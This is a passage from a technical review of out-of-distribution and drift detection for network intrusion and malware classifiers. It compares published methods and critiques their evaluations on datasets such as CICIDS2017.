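Corsini and Yang (2023) ran an early test of whether detectors developed in other fields work on network traffic. They used two public datasets from test networks, CICIDS2017 and its larger 2018 successor. Each of their three training scenarios combined benign traffic from the 2018 dataset with three of its attacks, and they tested the detectors on eight other attacks from the same dataset. The first scenario included password guessing against file-transfer (FTP) servers and two flooding attacks. The second replaced FTP with SSH, a remote-login service, and changed one of the flooding attacks. The third included botnet traffic and two further flooding attacks.

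Five of the six detectors appeared in earlier sections: maximum softmax probability, ODIN, Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and Monte Carlo dropout. Here, Monte Carlo dropout flags a record if its class probabilities vary too much between runs. The sixth measures how clearly a record belongs to one class by comparing its distances to each class's average feature vector.

The table gives the percentage of records from unseen attacks that each detector flagged when the classifier was trained in the ordinary way. The thresholds were meant to accept 95% of familiar traffic, so a detector that flagged records at random would score about 5%.

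| Detector | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 83.9 | 59.5 | 64.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 48.1 | 65.1 | 67.2 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 33.9 | 65.1 | 61.3 |
| ODIN | 20.6 | 51.4 | 58.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 20.7 | 32.3 | 33.4 |
| Class centres | 9.5 | 25.4 | 17.9 |

The nearest-neighbour detector did best on average, but it had a clear lead only in the first scenario. These totals count records, so the attacks with the most traffic dominate them. In the first scenario, botnet traffic and one flooding attack made up about 70% of the unseen attack records. The softmax detector caught none of the botnet records and the nearest-neighbour detector caught 97% of them, which accounts for much of the gap. But the nearest-neighbour detector caught only 1% of the records from a denial-of-service attack over HTTP, while the Mahalanobis detector caught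 all of them.

ODIN and Mahalanobis distance generally did worse than the two confidence-based methods, even though Corsini and Yang gave them an advantage by also using some attack traffic to tune them. Earlier results on images had shown the opposite. In this study, both detectors adjust each input before scoring it, changing every feature by the same small amount in the direction that moves the input towards its nearest class. They do this because it tends to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images.

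One step size suits every pixel of a photograph because the pixels share a bounded scale. A flow record mixes yes-or-no values, such as whether the destination is a well-known port, with counts and durations that have no upper limit. A step of 0.1 may barely change a duration, but it turns a "no" into an impossible value. Corsini and Yang suspect that the two detectors did badly because of this mixture of features, and they suggest using a separate step size for each feature.

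Corsini and Yang's explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. The smallest of the seven step sizes they tried was 0.0001, so tuning could have reduced the adjustment to almost nothing. The class-centre detector makes no adjustment and did even worse. Like Mahalanobis distance, it summarises each class by a single centre, which the nearest-neighbour detector does not do, so the problem may be that flow records don't cluster neatly around a centre. The classifier's last hidden layer also had only two features, a number they chose so that they could plot them. They checked that this did not harm classification, but two features give a detector little information for telling unfamiliar records from familiar ones.

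ODIN's poor result did not recur in a later test. *RPM-NET* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared ODIN with the maximum softmax probability on CICIDS2017 and on UNSW-NB15, an Australian dataset from 2015. ODIN had the higher AUROC on both, with 73.5% against 70.7% on CICIDS2017 and 81.7% against 78.7% on UNSW-NB15.

### What "almost 100%" leaves out

Because the detectors missed different attacks, Corsini and Yang combined them. Their largest ensemble applied the six detectors to each of two versions of the classifier and flagged a record if any of the twelve combinations did. It caught 99.1%, 93.3% and 96.9% of unseen attack records in the three scenarios. In the abstract, they describe this as "almost 100%" of malicious traffic.

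Combining detectors also raised false alarms on benign traffic from 5% for a single detector to as much as 36%. On a network with a million benign flows a day, 36% would be 360,000 false alarms a day. Some rise is unavoidable. If twelve detectors each flagged a random 5% of benign records independently, together they would flag $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%. A smaller ensemble of softmax, nearest neighbours and ODIN caught between 92% and 97% of the attack records with about half the false alarms. Corsini and Yang did not report how much a single detector would catch if they loosened its threshold until it also flagged 36% of benign traffic, so part of the larger ensemble's gain may come just from flagging more traffic.

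The totals also include attacks from the 2017 network, whose traffic was not used to train the classifiers. The twelve-member ensemble flagged at least 92% of the records of every attack type from that network, and all of the records for most types. Some of these types, such as FTP password guessing, were also in the 2018 training data. But the detectors also rejected more than 70% of the benign traffic from 2017.

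If most harmless records from a network set off an alarm, an alarm on a malicious record from that network is weak evidence that the detector recognised the attack. The detector could be reacting to differences between that network and the one it was trained on, such as their size, software or typical delays. Corsini and Yang's reverse experiment supports this reading. Detectors trained on 2017 traffic were less successful on some unseen attacks from 2017, including a botnet, but almost perfect on attacks from the other network, recorded in 2018, which also included a botnet. Corsini and Yang call this effect experimental bias. Leaving out the 2017 attacks lowers the ensemble's totals by about two points at most, so the bias barely inflates them. It matters more for a company that trains a detector on one network and installs it on another.

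The totals exclude infiltration attacks, in which an intruder gains a foothold on an internal computer and works from there. Corsini and Yang left them out because neither the classifier nor the detectors handled them well with the features available, and they describe infiltration as an example of the fourth situation above. "Almost 100%" therefore applies only to the other attacks, which were less like ordinary traffic.

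### Faults in CICIDS2017

All the studies in this section use CICIDS2017 or a corrected version of it, so its faults affect all of them. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded the dataset on a test network over a week in July 2017. An automated agent imitated 25 users while the attacking computers ran 14 types of attack. The institute published the raw packets together with labelled flow records from the program CICFlowMeter.

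*SAFE-NID* (Matejek, Gehani and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier investigations, by Engelen and colleagues (2021) and Liu and colleagues (2022), which found errors caused partly by bugs in CICFlowMeter. One error is the "TCP appendix". TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, closes a connection with a short exchange of packets that carry no content. When CICFlowMeter ends a flow too early, the leftover packets become a separate flow. The other main error is that attempted attacks that never delivered their malicious content are still labelled as attacks.

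Such records can make a detector's test score too low or too high. A leftover from an attack may look exactly like one from a harmless connection, so a detector that reasonably doesn't flag it is counted as missing an attack. But if leftovers are more common during attacks, a model can score well by recognising them while learning little about the attacks themselves.

A corrected version has to rebuild the flows from the raw packets and decide how to treat the failed attempts. Rosay and colleagues published one such version, Lycos2017, which has about 1.8 million flows and 13 attack types, not including infiltration. Matejek and colleagues instead worked with the packets directly. They dropped every packet without a payload, which removes the TCP appendices, but kept the failed attempts because a security team would want to see an attack begin. Results on these versions are therefore not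 directly comparable with each other or with results on the original.

Only the flows had labels, so Matejek and colleagues had to label each packet by matching it to a flow. The flow records give start times in local time, without a.m. or p.m. and sometimes only to the minute, although the average flow lasts 1.5 seconds. This meant that one packet could match several flows. They labelled a packet only if all the matching flows had the same label. This avoids wrong labels, but it may also discard the hardest cases, in which benign and malicious traffic passed between the same two machines at almost the same time.

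The test network was also unrealistic in ways that correct labels would not fix. The attacking computers had fixed addresses, and only two attack packets used UDP, the main alternative to TCP, whereas some real flooding attacks rely on it. A classifier given the addresses and protocol can identify the attacker without learning anything about attacks, so Matejek and colleagues removed both from its input.

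### Training the classifier on more detailed labels

Many security classifiers output only "benign" or "malicious", even when the training data includes the name of each attack. Corsini and Yang compared these two-class models with models that output the attack's name, like those used for the results above. With the two-class model, the softmax detector's rate fell from 33.9% to 8.9% in the first scenario and from 61.3% to 36.1% in the third, but barely changed in the second. The nearest-neighbour detector's rate fell by 9 to 12 percentage points in each scenario.

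This agrees with Li and colleagues' argument that a classifier learns only what separates its own classes. A model trained to tell a flood from a password-guessing attack must learn more about the traffic than one trained only to tell both from benign traffic, and some of that extra information also helps distinguish new attacks. A security team that already has detailed labels can therefore improve detection with little extra work by training on them.

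Corsini and Yang also tried centre loss, which adds a term to the training objective that pulls each record's features towards a centre for its class:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i \lVert f(x_i) - c_{y_i} \rVert^2.$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, $c_{y_i}$ is the centre of record $i$'s class, which the model also learns, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra term. A record two units from its centre adds four times as much to that term as one a single unit away, so training concentrates on records far from their centres. Corsini and Yang applied the term only to records that the classifier already labelled correctly, so that misclassified records would not shift the centres.

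Centre loss consistently improved detection with the two-class models. In the first scenario, it raised the softmax detector's score from 8.9% to 54.1% and the nearest-neighbour detector's from 73.3% to 85.0%. Results were mixed with models that classify attacks by type. Averaged over the three scenarios, the score rose from 29% to 53% for the Mahalanobis detector and from 18% to 43% for the class-centre detector. These gains are expected because both methods rely on compact clusters. The nearest-neighbour detector's average fell from 69% to 67%.

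Centre loss made detection of some attacks much worse, which the averages don't show. In the third scenario, it cut the nearest-neighbour detector's detection rate on SSH password guessing from 60% to 0.1%. In the first, it cut ODIN's rate on the HTTP denial-of-service attack from 100% to zero. Corsini and Yang suggest that the training sometimes pulls unfamiliar traffic towards the known classes too. A team that adopts centre loss would have to retest its detector on each attack separately.

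### A safeguard that reads packets

SAFE-NID, a system by Matejek and colleagues, classifies single packets so that it can act before an exchange ends. A transformer reads up to the first 1,500 bytes of the payload and some header fields, then labels the packet benign or malicious. The safeguard is a pair of normalising flows, the density models described earlier (unrelated to network flows). One learns the distribution of the transformer's internal features for benign packets, and the other learns it for malicious packets. For each new packet, the safeguard uses only the density model for the label the transformer assigned, and flags the packet if its features are improbable under that model.

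To show why a safeguard is necessary, Matejek and colleagues trained 14 classifiers on CICIDS2017, each with one attack type withheld. According to the abstract, existing models with over 99% accuracy on known attacks classify only 1% of novel ones correctly. In the detailed results, which are for a convolutional network, accuracy was that low for three of the 14 withheld attacks: the network recognised 0.3% of packets from FTP password guessing, 0.3% from SSH password guessing, and 0.02% from Heartbleed, which reads a server's memory through a bug in encryption software. For five others, it classified more than half of the packets as malicious, including 94% for password guessing against websites.

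They then tested the safeguard on three withheld attacks, chosen because they had many packets and because the classifier's accuracy on them had dropped steeply. AUROC in per cent:

| Classifier and detector | FTP guessing | SSH guessing | Infiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, maximum softmax | 40.3 | 19.2 | 31.7 |
| Transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5 | 98.2 | 95.5 |
| Transformer, normalising flows (SAFE-NID) | 99.4 | 99.0 | 96.7 |
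| Fully connected network, normalising flows | 86.4 | 91.2 | 88.2 |
| Convolutional network, normalising flows | 80.6 | 70.9 | 96.4 |

The abstract's claim of an AUROC "over 0.97" holds for the two password attacks, but the AUROC for infiltration is slightly lower. These results are for the best layer of each network, which Matejek and colleagues identified from the test results. The best layer for infiltration was not the best for the other two attacks, and a defender facing an unknown attack would not have test results for choosing a layer.

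Most of the improvement comes from the transformer and the use of its internal features. With the same transformer, Mahalanobis distance does nearly as well as the normalising flows. This reverses Corsini and Yang's finding that Mahalanobis distance does worse than confidence. Corsini and Yang adjusted the input and used two features, while Matejek and colleagues left the input unadjusted and used 64 to 256. Either difference could explain the change. Matejek and colleagues also used packets, so it remains unclear whether Mahalanobis distance can do better than confidence on flow records.

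The password-guessing attacks may be easier to detect than they sound. Their payloads average 44 bytes for FTP and 308 for SSH, so most of the 1,500 positions in the classifier's input are padding. Matejek and colleagues did not compare the safeguard with a simple check of payload length. Infiltration payloads are longer, averaging 908 bytes, and the results for them are less stable. At a threshold that flags 5% of familiar packets, SAFE-NID caught all of the password-guessing packets and 78% of the infiltration packets, the latter with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points over ten random splits of the data. This is still a substantial result on an attack that Corsini and Yang had set aside.

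The safeguard adds little delay. The transformer takes about 2,400 microseconds per packet and the normalising flows another 33 to 40, less than 2% more. The median packet in CICIDS2017 arrives almost 12 seconds before its network flow ends, so even a slow packet classifier can react much earlier than one that waits for a flow record. But a busy network carries many packets at once, and the system would handle only about 400 a second if it processed them one after another. The fully connected network is about 17 times as fast as the transformer, but its AUROC is 8 to 13 points lower.

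Matejek and colleagues also trained on CICIDS2017 and tested on UNSW-NB15, and vice versa. On test sets that were half malicious, the classifiers' accuracy fell from 99% to between 40% and 52%. Models trained on UNSW-NB15 labelled 82% of the benign packets in CICIDS2017 as malicious, which the researchers attribute partly to the spread of encrypted web traffic between the two recordings. At the 5% threshold, the safeguard flagged 73% of CICIDS2017 packets after training on UNSW-NB15, and 78% of UNSW-NB15 packets after training on CICIDS2017.

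They count every one of those flags as a success, although half the packets were harmless. The flags are justified as a warning not to trust the classifier on this network, because the classifier was no better than chance. But when used to find attacks, the flags have the same weakness as Corsini and Yang's detectors.

### Pulling benign traffic together

In *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026) train the classifier for detection from the start. Anomaly detectors that learn from benign traffic alone can in principle detect any attack, but they raise many false alarms. Ordinary classifiers learn from known attacks and rely on new ones resembling them. With the new loss function, CLAD, the model uses known attacks only to learn more precisely what benign traffic looks like.

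The model turns each flow record into a vector $z$ of length one and measures the distance between two records by the angle between their vectors:

$$d(z, z') = \frac{1 - z^\top z'}{2}.$$

The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles, and 1 if they are opposite. For each benign record $z$ in a training batch, the loss is

$$L(z) = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{b \in B} d(z, b)^2 + \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \big(1 - d(z, a)\big)^2,$$

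where $B$ contains the other benign records and $A$ the known attacks. The first term pulls benign records together, and the second pushes attacks to the opposite side. An attack at right angles to $z$ contributes 0.25 to the second average, and an attack opposite to $z$ contributes nothing. No term compares one attack with another, so attacks don't have to form groups. After training, a record's score depends only on its angle from the average benign direction.

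Wilkie and colleagues trained CLAD on Lycos2017 and withheld two attacks from training: Heartbleed and SQL injection, which inserts database commands through a web form. The false-alarm rates below are for a threshold that catches 95% of each attack's traffic. All figures are in per cent.

| Model | Heartbleed: AUROC | False alarms | SQL injection: AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAD | 99.6 | 0.7 | 99.8 | 0.3 |
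| Ordinary two-class classifier | 7.2 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 0.6 |
| DUAD, trained on benign traffic only | 98.7 | 1.9 | 88.4 | 21.9 |
| DAE-LR, trained on benign traffic only | 99.98 | 0.1 | 77.8 | 34.4 |

CLAD is the only model in the comparison that does well on both SQL injection and Heartbleed, though it is not much better than the best alternative on either. The ordinary classifier handles SQL injection almost as well, presumably because its training data includes other attacks on websites, but it ranks Heartbleed as more benign than most benign traffic. A detector trained without any attacks does slightly better than CLAD on Heartbleed. CLAD's consistency is valuable if it holds for more than two attacks, because a security team doesn't know in advance which kind of attack is coming.

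A bigger worry is that there may be too few attack records. Wilkie and colleagues do not give the counts for the two withheld attacks, but the smallest attack class in Lycos2017 has 11 records. SQL injection was also the rarest attack in Matejek and colleagues' version of the original data, with 19 packets. Catching 95% of 11 records means catching all 11, so one difficult record can determine the false-alarm rate. Wilkie and colleagues averaged results over 20 training runs, but they tested every run on the same records.

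Their analysis of the model's features also suggests that only a narrow margin separates new attacks from benign traffic. In a separate experiment with other withheld attacks, the average distance from the benign centre, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.004 for benign records, 0.04 for the withheld attacks and 1.9 for known attacks. By that measure, a known attack typically lies almost opposite the benign direction and a new attack about 17 degrees from it, whereas the theory predicts roughly 90 degrees for new attacks. The detector works because most benign records lie even closer to the centre, but a modest change in benign traffic might close the gap.

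In the same series of experiments, measuring the distance to the nearest neighbour instead of the benign centre lowered CLAD's AUROC from 99.96% to 64.5%. Nearest-neighbour distance had worked best for Corsini and Yang's ordinary classifiers, but its lead shrank under centre loss. The best distance measure therefore depends on how the developer trained the model.

CLAD processes a single flow record in 0.39 milliseconds and can process about 2.3 million records a second in large batches on one graphics card. An extension, CLOSR, also classifies known attacks by learning a separate set of directions for each class. It separated withheld attacks from known traffic with an AUROC of 97.4%, against 80.1% for the best earlier open-set method, but was slightly less accurate on the known classes than some of the earlier methods.

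In *Latent Sculpting for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Thapa Chhetri, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tried a similar idea on harder attacks from the original CICIDS2017. Their first stage pulls benign records into a compact ball and pushes known attacks outside it. Alone, this stage caught none of the withheld botnet records and almost none of the infiltration records, because nearly all of them fell inside the ball. A second stage fits a normalising flow to the benign records and flags any record at least as improbable as the least probable 15% of them. The full system caught 49% of botnet records and 79% of infiltration records on average.

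It also flagged about 18% of benign traffic, so these rates are hard to compare with those at a 5% threshold. The infiltration rate also varied widely between training runs. Three runs that differed only in their random starting point caught 97%, 44% and 94% of infiltration records. These percentages match 35, 16 and 34 out of 36, which suggests that the test set contained 36 such records. A developer who trained the system only once could therefore have reported excellent or poor results, depending on the starting point.

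### How new is a withheld attack?

The studies differ in what they withhold and in how much harmless traffic they are willing to flag.

| Study | Attacks withheld | Benign or familiar traffic flagged | Harmless traffic from a second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corsini and Yang | Eight at a time, without infiltration | 5% for one detector, up to 36% for twelve | Over 70% flagged |
| Matejek and colleagues | One at a time, with the safeguard tested on three | 5% | Counted as OOD |
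| Wilkie and colleagues | Heartbleed and SQL injection | 0.3% to 0.7% | Not tested |
| Thapa Chhetri and colleagues | Botnet, infiltration and two slow denial-of-service attacks | About 18% | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues (RPM-Net) | Four on CICIDS2017, three on UNSW-NB15 | Not reported | Not tested |

An attack withheld from training may be less new to some models than to others. Matejek and colleagues' classifier recognised 94% of password guessing against websites because the attack resembled others it was trained on. The FTP and SSH attacks both guess passwords with the same tool, Patator, yet a classifier trained on one recognised almost none of the other. A researcher therefore cannot judge from a description of the attacks how hard a test will be, and an average over several withheld attacks depends heavily on which attacks were chosen.

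All of these attacks are at least eight years old, and the researchers knew about them when they designed their systems. A real attacker may also study the detector and adapt to it, a case that Matejek and colleagues explicitly exclude.

Two detectors can also have the same AUROC when one would be far more useful. Zhang and colleagues propose a detector called RPM-Net. For each known class, it learns a point that represents what the class is not, and it flags records that lie too close to all of these points. On CICIDS2017, RPM-Net and an older method called EVM both had an AUROC of 96.0%. But the average precision, which is the share of flagged records that are unseen attacks, averaged over thresholds, was 65% for RPM-Net and 30% for EVM.

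The two methods were much closer on UNSW-NB15, with average precisions of 86% and 83%. The softmax detector's average precision was 79% on UNSW-NB15 but only 10% on CICIDS2017, although its AUROCs on the two datasets differed by just eight points. Unseen attacks were therefore probably much rarer in the CICIDS2017 test. When attacks are rare, precision depends mainly on the few benign records with the most abnormal scores, which hardly affect the AUROC.

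## How should detectors be tested when malware changes over time?

Researchers should test a malware detector one month at a time, on samples newer than everything in the training data, using only the labels that a security team would have had by then. Most recent studies order their samples by date but assume that correct labels are available immediately. Even a flawless test measures performance only against past attackers, who had never encountered the detector.

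The primary models in this section classify programs either as benign or malicious, or by malware family. A family is a group of malicious programs that share code or behaviour, often because one is a modified copy of another.

### Why a random split gives away the future

Suppose a new malware family appears in October and has 100 variants by December. If a researcher pools the year's samples and trains a model on a random 80% of them, the training set will include about 80 of those variants and the test set about 20. The model will recognise the 20 because they closely resemble the 80, but a model deployed in September would have been trained on none of them. The random split also leaves few families in the test set that are missing from the training set, and those are the families an out-of-distribution detector is supposed to find.

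*FARM* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2026) cites one study in which performance on later samples was up to 50% worse than on a random split, and another in which a model's score fell from 99% to 76% within six months. The drop was less steep in *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026), which trained a conventional model on Windows programs that had appeared by September 2019 and tested it on programs from each of the next 12 months. The model's F1 score fell from 0.975 to 0.91.

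Their own system, Trident, adds rules that a large language model wrote from records of what programs did when run, and its F1 score was 0.975 at both the start and the end of the year. But the language model, Gemini 3 Pro, is years newer than the test samples, and its training data may include reports about these malware families. Sorting the samples by date may therefore not keep later information out of the test.

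### The TESSERACT rules

Pendlebury and colleagues introduced TESSERACT, a set of rules for testing over time, in 2019. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *DRMD*, list its three conditions:

- Every training sample is older than every test sample.
- All the test samples in a comparison, benign and malicious, come from the same time window.
- The share of malware in the test set matches the share in the real world.

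The second rule matters because software changes even when nobody is attacking. If the benign apps date from 2021 and the malicious ones from 2023, a model can score well by recognising newer programming libraries.

The third rule matters because F1 depends on the share of test apps that are malicious. For example, a model might catch 90% of malware and wrongly flag 2% of benign apps. If half of 1,000 test apps are malicious, the model flags 450 of them and 10 benign ones, for an F1 score of 0.94. If only 100 are malicious, about the 10% share that McFadden and colleagues use for Android, it flags 90 of them and 18 benign ones, and F1 falls to 0.87.

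TESSERACT summarises performance with the area under time, or AUT. If a model scores $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_N$ in $N$ consecutive test periods, its AUT is the mean of the midpoints between neighbouring scores:

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1} \left( \frac{F_1 + F_2}{2} + \frac{F_2 + F_3}{2} + \dots + \frac{F_{N-1} + F_N}{2} \right).$$

Suppose a team trains a model on apps from 2021 and tests it on apps from January to April 2022, with monthly F1 scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, so the AUT, their mean, is 0.70. A model that scored 0.70 every month would have the same AUT but would perform much better in April. Researchers therefore need to report the monthly scores alongside the AUT.

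### New families and changed families

When a classifier identifies malware families, a program may be unfamiliar because its family was absent from training (a semantic shift) or because a known family has changed (a covariate shift). The detector should flag a program from a new family, since any label the classifier assigns will be wrong. If a known family has changed, the classifier may still be right, and a flag may waste an analyst's time.

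A test should also report results for each malware family, because families change at different rates. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) describes work on Android by Chow and colleagues, who traced the loss of performance to particular malware families and found that benign apps contributed very little.

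CADE, which Yang and colleagues published in 2021, looks for unfamiliar programs by their distance from known classes. It first trains an autoencoder to compress each program's features into a short vector. A contrastive loss shapes these vectors by comparing programs in pairs. In its standard form, a pair at distance $d$ adds

$$d^2 \ \text{ if the classes match, and } \ \max(0,\, m - d)^2 \ \text{ if they differ,}$$

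where $m$ is the separation that training aims for. With $m = 10$, two programs from different families at distance 4 add 36, and at distance 12 they add nothing. Training therefore gathers each family together and pushes the families apart.

CADE then measures how far a new program lies from the centre of each family and compares that distance with those of the family's training samples. Suppose family A's samples typically lie 1 unit from their centre, give or take 0.2, and family B's lie 3 units from theirs, give or take 1. A program 2 units from A's centre and 4 from B's is 1 unit farther out than is typical for either family. That is five times A's spread of 0.2 but equal to B's spread of 1, so CADE accepts the program as a plausible member of B. It flags a program only if it is too far from every family.

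FARM, by Guldemir and colleagues, builds on this idea for Windows malware. Its loss compares three programs at a time, so that each program lies closer to a member of its own family than to one from another family. FARM also lets a family form several clusters, each with its own limit. The team trained it on 500 samples from each of eight families, then tested it on newer samples from those families and on eight other families withheld from training.

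On the newer samples, FARM identified the right family 81% of the time and flagged 32% of samples. It flagged 79% of those it would have misclassified, which is useful, but more than half of its flags fell on samples it would have classified correctly. Results varied enormously by family. It classified every newer sample of hotbar and yuner correctly. Among the simda samples that it did not flag, 42% got the wrong family. (The paper's figure of 21% divides by all 500 samples, flagged or not.)

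FARM flagged 84% of samples from the withheld families, but only 20% of those from vobfus. Vobfus often installs fareit and zbot, which were both in the training set, and its samples lay close to samples from those families. When the team retrained without those two families, vobfus formed a separate cluster. As with network attacks, how new a family is depends on which other families the model was trained on.

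In the same tests, CADE flagged 96% of samples from withheld families, more than FARM did, but only 64% of its flags were correct, compared with 84% for FARM. Guldemir and colleagues prefer FARM for its higher average F1 score, 0.83 against 0.77. However, FARM's F1 score had a standard deviation of 0.20 across the eight families, and a team that worries more about missed samples than false alarms might prefer CADE.

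When at least ten flagged samples form a cluster, FARM can add the cluster's centre as a new reference point without retraining. This gave an average F1 score of 0.85 on the withheld families, and full retraining on at least 100 samples raised it to 0.94. However, the researchers introduced new families one at a time, so the flagged samples never came from two new families at once. Some withheld families were also older than some training families. The test treats WannaCry, which spread in 2017, as new and GandCrab, which appeared in 2018, as known.

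### Conformal evaluation

Conformal evaluation measures how unusual a program is compared with known examples of the class that the model assigns to it. Transcend (Jordaney et al., 2017) applied it to malware, and Transcendent (Barbero et al., 2022) improved the calibration. The method works with any classifier that can supply a score $s$ for how poorly a sample fits a class.

The developer first computes this score for a calibration set of labelled samples and stores the scores separately for each class. If $S$ is the set of stored scores for the predicted class, the p-value of a new sample is

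$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of scores in } S \text{ that are at least } s}{|S| + 1}.$$

Suppose the score is one minus the model's probability for the class, and $S$ holds 99 scores for malware. The model classifies a new app as malware with a probability of 0.70, so $s = 0.30$. If only three of the stored scores are at least 0.30, then $p = 4/100 = 0.04$, and a detector that rejects p-values below 0.05 sends the app to an analyst. If the model often gave malware lower probabilities and 30 stored scores were at least 0.30, $p$ would be 0.31 and the detector would accept the same classification. When many more p-values are low than expected from the calibration set, the incoming data has probably changed.

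A p-value is only as informative as the score used to compute it. If the model confidently classifies a new malware family as benign, a score based on the model's predicted probability is low, so the p-value is high and the detector accepts the wrong prediction.

Transcendent offers several ways to calibrate. The simplest holds back one part of the training data, and another, which takes more computation, holds back several parts in turn. Researchers now often compare other methods with Transcendent. Kalný and colleagues used six families of Windows malware to compare it with a method that tracks how the rules in a decision tree change over time, and found that no approach was best for every pair of families.

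*FIRCE* (Barrett, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to network intrusion detection. It evaluates traffic in chunks and retrains the classifier when low p-values indicate drift. The team recorded traffic from ten household devices, such as smart-home and security products, while launching flooding attacks against them. A second recording added a new attack and served as the drifted data. The team also trained on two public datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2018, and tested on the same second recording.

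The F1 scores were very high, but they are weak evidence on whether detecting drift helped. With the simplest calibration, FIRCE never retrained when it started from two of the three training sets. After training on the team's own data, its F1 score was still 0.9999, compared with 0.9998 to 1.0000 for the versions that did retrain. After training on UNSW-NB15, it was 0.993, compared with 0.986 to 0.995. The training recording already contained a flood of web requests, and the new attack was another one, so the traffic may not have changed enough to require retraining.

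Barrett and colleagues also propose a faster calibration that trains one model instead of several. It cut running time by 14% on their own data and by 60% to 64% on the other two datasets. But their published algorithm takes the calibration scores from the model's training samples. Models tend to be more confident about those samples than about new ones, so ordinary new traffic may get p-values that are too low.

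### Learning when to defer to an analyst

Most systems train a classifier first and then choose a threshold for sending samples to an analyst. DRMD, by McFadden and colleagues, learns both decisions together through reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from rewards. The agent can label each Android app benign or malware, or defer to an analyst.

The agent earns a reward for a correct answer and loses the same amount for a wrong one. The amount is ten times as large for malware and increases with the app's date, so that training gives more weight to recent apps. For a malicious app dated six months after the start of the training data, it is 30. If the agent defers, it loses 300 if its most likely answer would have been right and earns 3 if that answer would have been wrong. A small fixed penalty can also apply.

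Under these rewards, an agent that knew the true odds would never defer. Whenever the most likely answer is wrong, the other answer is right and would earn 30 instead of the 3 for deferring. DRMD does defer, presumably because it learns the odds imperfectly.

The team used two collections of apps, Transcendent's (259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018) and Hypercube (159,839 apps from 2021 to 2023), each with about 10% malware. They trained on the first year and tested on later months. They described each app with two feature sets, Drebin (10,000 features) and Ramda (379 features). The table gives DRMD's AUT, multiplied by 100, with its lead over the best conventional classifier in brackets. Where DRMD could defer, the conventional classifiers deferred the same number of apps.

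| Set-up | Hypercube, Drebin | Hypercube, Ramda | Transcendent, Drebin | Transcendent, Ramda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify only | 60.8 (−3.7) | 44.4 (+10.5) | 58.0 (+5.4) | 49.7 (+8.6) |
| Agent may also defer | 67.4 (+3.0) | 53.8 (+42.7) | 61.1 (+8.3) | 55.4 (+23.4) |
| Classify, and retrain on 400 new labels a month | 77.4 (+1.8) | 51.5 (+6.2) | 73.4 (−8.2) | 60.4 (−2.9) |

McFadden and colleagues report average gains of 5.18 ± 5.44 points for classification alone, 14.49 ± 12.86 with deferral, and 10.06 ± 10.81 with deferral and retraining. The ± figures are standard deviations across set-ups and are about as large as the gains. The team ran each set-up once, so part of this spread could be due to chance.

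The biggest gain, 42.7 points, comes more from a drop in the conventional classifiers' scores than from an improvement in DRMD's. Their best score fell from 33.9 to 11.1 when they had to defer their least certain apps, perhaps because those included much of the malware they would have detected. DRMD's score rose by nine points to 53.8, which is still poor, and it deferred about 630 apps a month, or 14% of an average month's apps. McFadden and colleagues cite an upper estimate of 10,000 new apps a day for Google's app store and a review capacity of 80 a day for an average company. Deferring 14% of 10,000 apps would mean 1,400 reviews a day.

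In the last row of the table, DRMD is ahead in two columns and behind in the other two, so a team that can obtain 400 labels a month may gain nothing from switching to DRMD.

### Retraining only when the data changes

In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (August 2026), Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues asked whether drift detection could reduce retraining. They trained classifiers to tell apart the five largest families in KronoDroid, a collection of Android malware. They sorted each family's samples by date and split them into batches of 50, with 30 for training and 20 for testing.

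Their preferred trigger is a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the samples in a batch. If 5 of 50 samples fall outside, the ratio of samples outside to samples inside is 5/45, or 0.11. If 15 of the next 50 fall outside the same boundary, the ratio rises to 15/35, or 0.43. When the change in this ratio exceeds a threshold, the system retrains the classifier and redraws the boundary. A second trigger measures how well the samples cluster, and a third tests statistically whether two batches have the same distribution. The results below are for a small neural network, averaged over 20 pairings of malware families.

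| When the classifier retrains | Accuracy (%) | Retraining avoided (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5 | 100 |
| One-class boundary signals drift | 94.9 | 65 |
| Clustering signals drift | 94.8 | 58 |
| Statistical test signals drift | 93.8 | 69 |
| At every batch | 96.7 | 0 |

The study shows that retraining about a third as often reduces accuracy only slightly. Because it didn't compare drift detection with a fixed schedule, such as retraining at every third batch, it doesn't show whether drift detection identifies the right times to retrain.

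They also tuned every classifier on test data, because their batches were too small to set aside separate samples for tuning, and they call the results an upper bound. They argue that the comparison is still fair because all the methods had this advantage, but the tuning probably exaggerates the benefit of retraining. The classifier that never retrained was tuned only on the first batch, while each retrained one was tuned on a batch that it then had to classify. The tests also included no benign apps, so they do not measure how often a retrained model would raise a false alarm on harmless software.

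### Late labels, disputed labels and wrong dates

Kalný and colleagues point out that correct labels for malware often arrive late. *Learn to Adapt* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2022) estimates that labelling 100 samples from a daily stream of a million, or 0.01%, would take eight hours of continuous work. If labels take two months to arrive, a model retrained at the end of April will have no labelled examples of malware that appeared after February.

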